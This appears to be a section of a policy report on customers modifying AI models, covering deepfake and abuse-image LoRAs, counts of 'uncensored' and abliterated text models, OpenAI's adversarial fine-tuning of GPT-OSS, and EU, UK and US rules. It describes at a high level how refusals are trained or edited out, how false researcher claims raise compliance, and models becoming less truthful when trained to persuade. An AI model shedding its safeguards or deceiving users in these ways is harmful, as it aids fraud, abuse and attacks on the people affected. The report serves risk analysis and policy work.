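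Many of the targets weren't film stars or singers. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Makers trained most of the models with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs as few as 20 pictures of someone, a good home computer and about 15 minutes.

It is harder to tell how many of these models people use for sexual images. About 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and only 77 had the tag "nude", but Civitai bans sexual pictures of real people, so makers have a reason to hide that purpose. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what users make on their own computers. Some of the 14.9 million downloads were probably for harmless fan pictures, but a user can make any number of sexual images with a single download.

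The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, has documented a more direct link to victims. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark-web forum that offered 202 custom models when its analysts examined it in December 2025. Some were trained to reproduce the likeness of known abuse victims. The analysts also find realistic AI images that show children they recognize from earlier abuse in scenes that never happened. Britain has since outlawed models made to generate such imagery.

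The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its figures for still images rose from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the number of videos depends partly on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

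These totals include AI imagery of every origin, so they don't show how much came from fine-tuned models. Reports from children have the same limitation. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, says a British removal service had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

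### Text models without refusals

Counts of text models without refusals range from about 3,500 to more than 11,000, mainly because researchers count different things. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covering January 2024 to early March 2026, the security firm 10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort the results. It found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

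In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models. They started with a small set of known examples and used a program to trace which models and datasets each new model came from. All 84 models in a random sample they tested were uncensored. But their definition includes raw models that never had safety training. The most popular model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is one of these, so its popularity is weak evidence of demand for models with refusals removed.

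A third count covers only abliteration, which edits refusals out of the weights. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. A free tool now automates abliteration. Its developer told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026, carried by The Irish Times). The developer has an incentive to give a large number, and the 3,500 may include copies, since 10a Labs counted only about 800 originals made with the tool by early March.

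Anyone looking for an open-weight model with its refusals removed is likely to find one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) looked for public versions of this kind for ten open-weight models and found them for nine. Deleting the original uploads wouldn't remove these versions from circulation, because other people have usually copied them. 10a Labs describes an account with 936 copies that has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though other copies of its models remain available elsewhere.

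### What people do with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored text model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This category includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include much that isn't criminal. The largest group, 37% of all the applications, was general chatbots. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or about seven each, so most of them probably have few users.

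The developer of the hacking tools that 10a Labs examined adapted an existing uncensored model for criminal use through prompts, connected tools and interface design, without training it further.

Some criminal services seem to attract customers. Lin and colleagues checked seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. The researchers also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. An earlier investigation of 212 malicious applications found that uncensored open models were among the eight models they used.

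Companies also sell hosted access to models without refusals, so customers don't need their own hardware. 10a Labs describes a marketplace that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for a general uncensored model and $0.50 for a role-play version. The marketplace paid a well-known maker of uncensored models to produce one. At least one WormGPT imitation uses the marketplace's service or that model. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, describes a newer subscription service advertised for testing computer security and generating synthetic data.

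Other people run these models on their own servers. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which found thousands of internet servers running open models outside the big AI platforms. In hundreds of cases, the guardrails had been removed. This is evidence that people deploy such models, but it doesn't establish what they use them for.

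Evidence of harm from modified text models is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a cybercrime forum member who wanted help with scam calls and got a recommendation for the abliteration tool. Neither story includes a completed crime. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cites a tracker with more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to over 70 deaths. But the tracker covers AI tools in general, including unmodified ones.

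The lack of traced cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because a model run on a private computer leaves no record with a provider, and police may not know that a suspect used one. Without traced cases, claims about how much harm these models cause are based largely on what the models could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

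They began by rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment of the training settings it kept its general ability. The model is about six times as large as any in the reward-training experiments described earlier, so size alone doesn't prevent refusals from being trained away, at least by a company with OpenAI's training system.

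Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with a web browser and specialist material for biology, and on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and similar sources for cybersecurity. They compared the results in both fields with OpenAI's closed o3 model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also compared the results with three leading open models.

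| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
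| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI's framework calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group judged the adversarially trained GPT-OSS to be below High too, in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

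In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The specialist training took the most expertise but seems to have contributed less. In cybersecurity, GPT-OSS had never refused the test questions and made little use of the browser, and its gains on professional puzzles were too small to distinguish from chance. So even a well-funded attacker may get most of the benefit from the easiest change.

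The comparison made GPT-OSS look more dangerous relative to rival open models than it was, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models. But the attack used fairly little data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have achieved more. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release.

Newer open models have made much of the reassurance out of date. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in July 2026. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Its guardrails didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits. A year earlier, GPT-OSS had failed completely on the simulated networks it was tested on, though the two tests are too different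 to compare directly.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that open models now trail closed ones by only a few months, and that in September Anthropic called GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that warning because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the government evaluation of Kimi K3 is consistent with it.

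Wallace and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. If every developer compares its model only with the open models already available, each release can look like a small increase even as the increases add up to a dangerous level.

### If such models are already free, what would easier training add?

Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse requests has no reason to train one on a plain-language goal. The Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and downloading a version with the guardrails already removed is even easier. Training with a reward takes longer, costs more and can go wrong in more ways.

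Many users don't need a modified model, because a false explanation is sometimes enough to get harmful help. Removing a model's safety training still makes it considerably more likely to comply. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with requests for help with terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. Two of the models had had their safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

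Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. By its own assessment, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond this. Sceptics' further argument, that harmful information is available through a search engine anyway, is therefore too simple. But most of those models still had their safety training, so this is evidence about AI models in general more than about fine-tuning.

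Training from a plain-language description could still add to the risk because it requires less skill, can produce behaviour beyond compliance, and could give people access to stronger models on hosted services.

There is good evidence that tools requiring less skill lead to more modified models. Before the automated abliteration tool came out in November 2025, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the total number of makers since 2024 grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. The tool can't explain the whole increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, but people also made roughly 150 a month by other methods, well above the earlier average. Some of the increase may also have come from models being easier to find by keyword because their makers mentioned the tool.

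More models didn't clearly lead to more use, however. New GitHub applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but the increase began before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the increase to the spread of software that installs and runs a model with a single command. For text models, making existing models easier to run may have mattered more than making new ones easier to create.

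With image models, however, each new target requires new training, because a model that depicts one actress is useless to someone who wants pictures of a classmate. The IWF says LoRA has moved production from technical specialists to ordinary users. Hawkins and colleagues likewise consider cheap fine-tuning the main cause of the rise in deepfake models, although image quality also improved with the release of Flux in August 2024. By that December, 44% of new Flux LoRA models on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

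**Tailored behaviour.** Plain-language training would matter most if some harmful uses of text models needed a separate model for each purpose, as deepfakes do. Laboratory studies make this plausible. El and Zou's models learned to win over an audience, and some became less truthful in the process. A fraudster might want a model trained to gain a victim's trust, because removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it good at that.

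There is little sign of such training outside the laboratory, except that people do fine-tune text models specifically for sexual role-play. The hacking tools in 10a Labs' study relied on prompts, and OpenAI's specialist training added little to what GPT-OSS could do with a browser and no refusals. Criminals may find prompts good enough, or they may lack the skill to train a model. Easier training would be dangerous only if the second explanation is right, and the available evidence doesn't show which one is.

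**Stronger hosted models.** A hosted service could give customers a better model than any they could download or run themselves. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the difference in compliance with harmful requests between safety-trained models and versions without safeguards often grows with model size. Removing the refusals from a stronger model would therefore tend to release more harmful capability than removing them from a weaker one.

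For closed models, this risk is smaller than it was in 2025, because few customers can still fine-tune them. Researchers have defeated safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, but none of the misuse studies describes a criminal doing so. If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a criminal who can't fine-tune the best closed model may soon be able to fine-tune an open one of similar ability.

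Hosted training of the largest open-weight models may be the bigger concern. Hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home, so the cost and difficulty of the hardware limit who can misuse one. Tinker removes much of that obstacle, although its provider can cut off customers who misuse a model on its servers. A seller in a country with lax rules might not cut them off. *Guardrails Under Test* warns about this kind of service, and the commercial sale of smaller models without refusals suggests there is a market for it.

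### What people gain from changing their models

Many of the same changes have legitimate uses, so a count of modified models includes models made for those uses. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska, said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. OpenAI's worst-case test also depended on a model that didn't refuse, since refusals would have hidden what GPT-OSS could do.

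The safeguards of hosted services can block people who build moderation systems. OpenAI and Microsoft rejected training files from customers building such systems. Those customers could have trained an open-weight model on the material on their own computers, without a provider's permission.

Ordinary users benefit from fewer needless refusals, for example when a pharmacist asks about a fatal dose. Nobody seems to have measured how often people choose an uncensored model for this reason. 10a Labs classified 75% of the applications it found as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, so that figure doesn't show how common legitimate uses are.

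Some supporters of open models consider control a benefit in itself. The developer of the abliteration tool objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that unrestricted models shouldn't be available only to the powerful. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, argues more moderately in the MIT Technology Review article that open models help prevent a concentration of power. Open models also have practical benefits, since a hospital or government office can run one without sending confidential data to another company and can adapt it to local rules.

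Most of these benefits don't require a model that answers everything. A security company needs help breaking into its clients' software, with their permission, but it doesn't need instructions for making a nerve agent. Training against a written criterion could in principle give it a more limited model than the ones on Hugging Face, provided the criterion also rewards refusing requests unrelated to the company's work. Otherwise the model may start answering those requests too, because training away one kind of refusal tends to weaken the others.

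## Who is responsible when a customer changes a model, and what rules are proposed?

A person who changes a model can commit a crime if they make the new version for a banned purpose, and can break the model's licence if they remove its safeguards. But the main AI safety laws in the European Union and the United States place duties on companies that train large models, and almost no customer's fine-tuning is big enough to count. These laws therefore generally don't require a customer who removes a model's safety behaviour to test the result.

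Suppose the shop trains a Llama model on Tinker to give customers what they asked for, then hires another firm to run the chatbot. If the chatbot gives out a neighbour's address, each company can blame another. Meta's original model would have refused. Thinking Machines ran the training but may never have seen the criterion. The shop wrote the criterion but never asked for addresses, and the firm running the chatbot trained nothing. Under European data protection law, the shop is fairly clearly responsible for this harm, because it decides how its customers' data are used. Responsibility for most other harms is less clear.

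### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for the systems that companies build from them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

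In guidelines issued that July, the European Commission (2025) explained when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used in the original training. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

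The guidelines' annex describes two ways to estimate computing, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. Engineers often use a rule of thumb for the second:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a customer then rewards the model for answering harmful requests. We deliberately assume a large run of 1,000 prompts, far more than the 64 that Liu and colleagues used. If the model writes 80,000 answers in total, at 500 tokens each including the prompt, the run uses 40 million tokens.

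| Part of the calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| **One third of the original** | **2.4 × 10²³** |
| Writing the answers: 2 × 8 billion × 40 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing them with the frozen copy, for the drift penalty | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Updating the weights: 6 × 8 billion × 40 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| **Whole run** | **3.2 × 10¹⁸** |

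The run is about 75,000 times too small to reach the threshold. Counting the work of a 70-billion-parameter judge model that read 1,000 tokens for every answer would bring the total to 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, still about 17,000 times too small. Even the lower fixed threshold is about 10,000 times the size of the run without the judge.

The model's size doesn't affect this comparison, because the number of parameters appears on both sides and cancels out. To reach the threshold of a third of the original training computing, the customer would need about three trillion tokens of practice answers, or six billion answers of this length. Removing refusals takes very little computing, so it falls far below the threshold.

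Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission assesses significant change case by case and generally presumes it above the one-third threshold. One could therefore argue that a small training run that removes the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. But the Commission's own FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" above one third, so a customer could reasonably rely on the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

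Lowering the threshold would have a limited effect. The Commission requires anyone who crosses it to document only the modification, meaning the changes made and the new training data. The duty to test for serious risks applies only to systemic-risk models. Under a stricter threshold, a customer who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to stop refusing requests might therefore only have to document that change and the data used.

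### Who answers below the threshold?

In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider, even though it didn't make the change. This is hard to apply to open-weight models, since Meta can't document what thousands of strangers do to Llama. Orrick sees an exception when someone puts a modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. On that reading, a person who publishes an uncensored Llama under a new name could become its provider after a few minutes of training. The Commission's FAQ doesn't mention such an exception for small changes, so relying on it would be risky for either side.

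Most customers, though, put a model inside a product rather than selling the model itself. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that does this under its own brand after modest fine-tuning has the duties of an AI system's provider, while the model's original provider keeps the duties attached to the model. The system duties depend on the use. A shop with a parcel chatbot has to tell people that they are talking to AI. If the shop trained a model to rank job applicants, it would be building a high-risk system, with much heavier requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that modifying a high-risk system can also move the provider's responsibilities to whoever modified it.

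This scheme seems to have no separate role for a company that only sells training as a service. Its definition of a provider covers anyone who has a model developed, which describes the customer better than the training company. OpenAI and Amazon have duties for the models they make themselves, but customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service can train models that neither they nor Thinking Machines originally made.

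The EU changed several dates in 2026 but apparently did not change the one-third rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the amendments in July's "Digital Omnibus", which postpones the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and those on safety components in products to August 2028. It lists no change for people who modify models. The Commission planned to review compute thresholds this year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), so the thresholds may still change.

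Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, but it seems in no hurry to do so. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

### Laws about what a model is for

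Criminal law has no compute threshold. Liability depends on what someone made and why, so it can apply to a home user who trained a model for 15 minutes.

Britain has gone furthest here. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. "Thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which should easily cover a file of fine-tuned weights.

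Parliament has passed this offence, but it may not be in force yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but its official text still marked the section as not in force on 25 August. Section 77 was also not in force on that date. It would punish people who run or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Making or possessing the images was already a crime.

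A companion offence, in force since 29 June, covers tools for making fake intimate images of people, often called nudification tools. The test under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think someone made, adapted or supplied the tool for that use. A maker on a site like Civitai therefore might not avoid liability just by leaving a sexual label off a deepfake model. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone isn't an offence. Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on applying the new law, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

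These offences are useful against the person who writes a harmful criterion. A paragraph asking for sexual images of a named classmate leaves very little doubt about what the writer wanted, and less than a folder of photographs would. Training from a description could therefore give prosecutors better evidence of purpose, if they can obtain it.

How the offences apply to a training service is less clear. Both exempt internet companies that store a user's files without knowing what they are and remove them promptly once they find out. That fits a site where people share finished models, but a training service does more than store files, because its own computers produce the new weights. A company that possessed or supplied a child abuse tool can also argue that it didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was, but that defence doesn't cover making or adapting one. No court has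 had to decide which of these a training service is doing.

Both offences concern images, but Britain has older laws with a similar structure that could apply to text models. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers making or adapting an "article", including a program or data, intending that someone will use it for hacking. The Fraud Act 2006 has an equivalent offence for fraud, which would probably cover training a model to win a victim's trust before asking for money. Neither law covers someone who removes a model's refusals with no particular crime in mind.

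The EU's new Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had to comply by 2 December 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the ban works differently for providers and for deployers, the AI Act's term for organizations and professionals who use a system. Deployers break it by using a system to make such content, while providers break it by selling a system built for that purpose or one without reasonable measures to prevent it. Removing an image generator's safeguards and selling it could therefore be illegal even if the seller didn't care what buyers did with it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't treat private individuals as deployers, so deepfakes that a teenager makes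 at home are a matter for national criminal law.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, and federal policy relies heavily on voluntary commitments from large developers. These commitments can cover how a company tests its own models before release, but they can't bind anyone else who downloads a model and retrains it.

State laws mostly have the same limit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and they must report on each new or substantially modified model when they release it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards a developer's total computing, but the example run above is about 30 million times smaller than the threshold. So the law applies to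 OpenAI when it modifies its own model, but not to the customer. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also targets the biggest developers.

Texas comes closer to the British approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. It also prohibits developing a system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. These prohibitions don't depend on a model's size, so they could plausibly apply to a small fine-tuning run. But "sole intent" is hard to prove for a general model that has many other uses.

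The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The person who trained the model commits no offence under the Act unless they also publish the images. Britain also has a law on outputs, but it applies before publication. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence there to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

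### What licences forbid

Some developers try to fill the gap with contracts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), last revised in July, applies to the company's models and any modified versions. Among other things, it bars users from making malicious code, scams, weapons capable of mass casualties, and sexual images of real people without their consent. Customers who let others use a model through their product are responsible for what those users do.

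The policy also forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" built-in measures, but it ties this ban to prohibited conduct or content. The most natural reading is that a pharmacist may train away needless refusals about doses, but a fraudster may not train away refusals to write scams. The ban on malicious code has no exception for testing a client's software with permission, so a security company would need a separate written agreement.

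Another clause requires anyone who deploys a model to tell users about its known material risks. If the shop tested its chatbot and found that it now gave out addresses, it would have to disclose the problem or fix it, but it would have nothing to disclose if it never tested.

Other licences vary widely. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.3 forbids deliberately removing safety measures, whatever the purpose. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit attempts to get around safety filters and require anyone who passes on a modified version to pass on the restrictions too. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits practically any change, and many Qwen models carry the similarly permissive Apache licence. OpenAI also chose Apache for GPT-OSS and, in a short policy, asks users to obey the law. Several of the researchers trained the refusals out of GPT-OSS-20B, which its licence does not forbid.

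Enforcing any of this is easy only while the model stays on a server. Once someone downloads the model, the company has to discover a breach and then identify who committed it. A developer can ask Hugging Face to take down a published model that breaks its terms, or sue whoever modified it for breach of contract. It could also claim copyright infringement, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a program rather than a person computed them. Thousands of models with their refusals removed remain on Hugging Face, including versions of Llama and Gemma, which suggests that developers rarely try these remedies.

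A licence has some effect on companies with a reputation to protect. A bank's lawyers will read the terms, and the bank will probably follow them. Licences therefore help much more with careless customers than with malicious ones.

### Rival proposals

Identity checks on customers who train models are the least disruptive idea, and OpenAI has already used them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should verify their customers, as banks do, and report the biggest training runs. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. Both plans covered the training of powerful new models, so a $20 job that removes a model's refusals would go unreported. A rule for fine-tuning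 would have to cover every small customer, and its main targets could still train an open-weight model on their own computers. Such a rule makes more sense for models too large to train at home.

Others propose basing access on how capable the model is. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to publish and that developers could offer outsiders graded access instead. Its lead author, Elizabeth Seger, also defends open models as a check on concentrated power. Microsoft's invitations to train GPT-5 are a commercial form of graded access. One problem is that the company chooses whom to invite. A trustworthy university in a poor country or a small security firm may not be invited, and the company may be turning away a future competitor. Graded access would also soon stop being effective if open models catch up with closed ones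 within months.

A legal duty to test models after modifying them would address accidental damage, which the other proposals mostly don't cover. Microsoft already recommends such tests, though that is much weaker than supporting a legal duty. The tests can be cheap, but criminals wouldn't comply, and a small company could pass a standard test and still have a harmful model. Putting the duty on training services would at least give regulators a few dozen companies to inspect instead of every business with a chatbot.

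The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it, as the manufacturer. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether it adds a hazard or increases the risk, and the change need not use a third of the computing that trained the original model. A company that trained away a medical chatbot's warnings could have to compensate an injured patient. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help most fraud victims, and victims can recover money only from someone they can identify and who can pay. The directive could also be hard on honest customers, who may weaken a model's refusals without knowing it.

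California nearly put more of the responsibility on the original developer. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that their models, including versions fine-tuned by others, didn't pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the threat of liability would discourage companies from publishing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Li's objection is strong for uses that nobody could foresee, but weaker for the removal of refusals, which happens to nearly every popular open-weight model and which OpenAI tested for before releasing GPT-OSS.

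Leaving training open has support well beyond the makers of uncensored models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. A year earlier, under a different president, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them, and advised the government to monitor risks and be ready to act. Waiting for evidence is riskier here than in cases where mistakes can be corrected, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the evidence arrives after a dangerous model has been released, a new restriction would apply only to later models.
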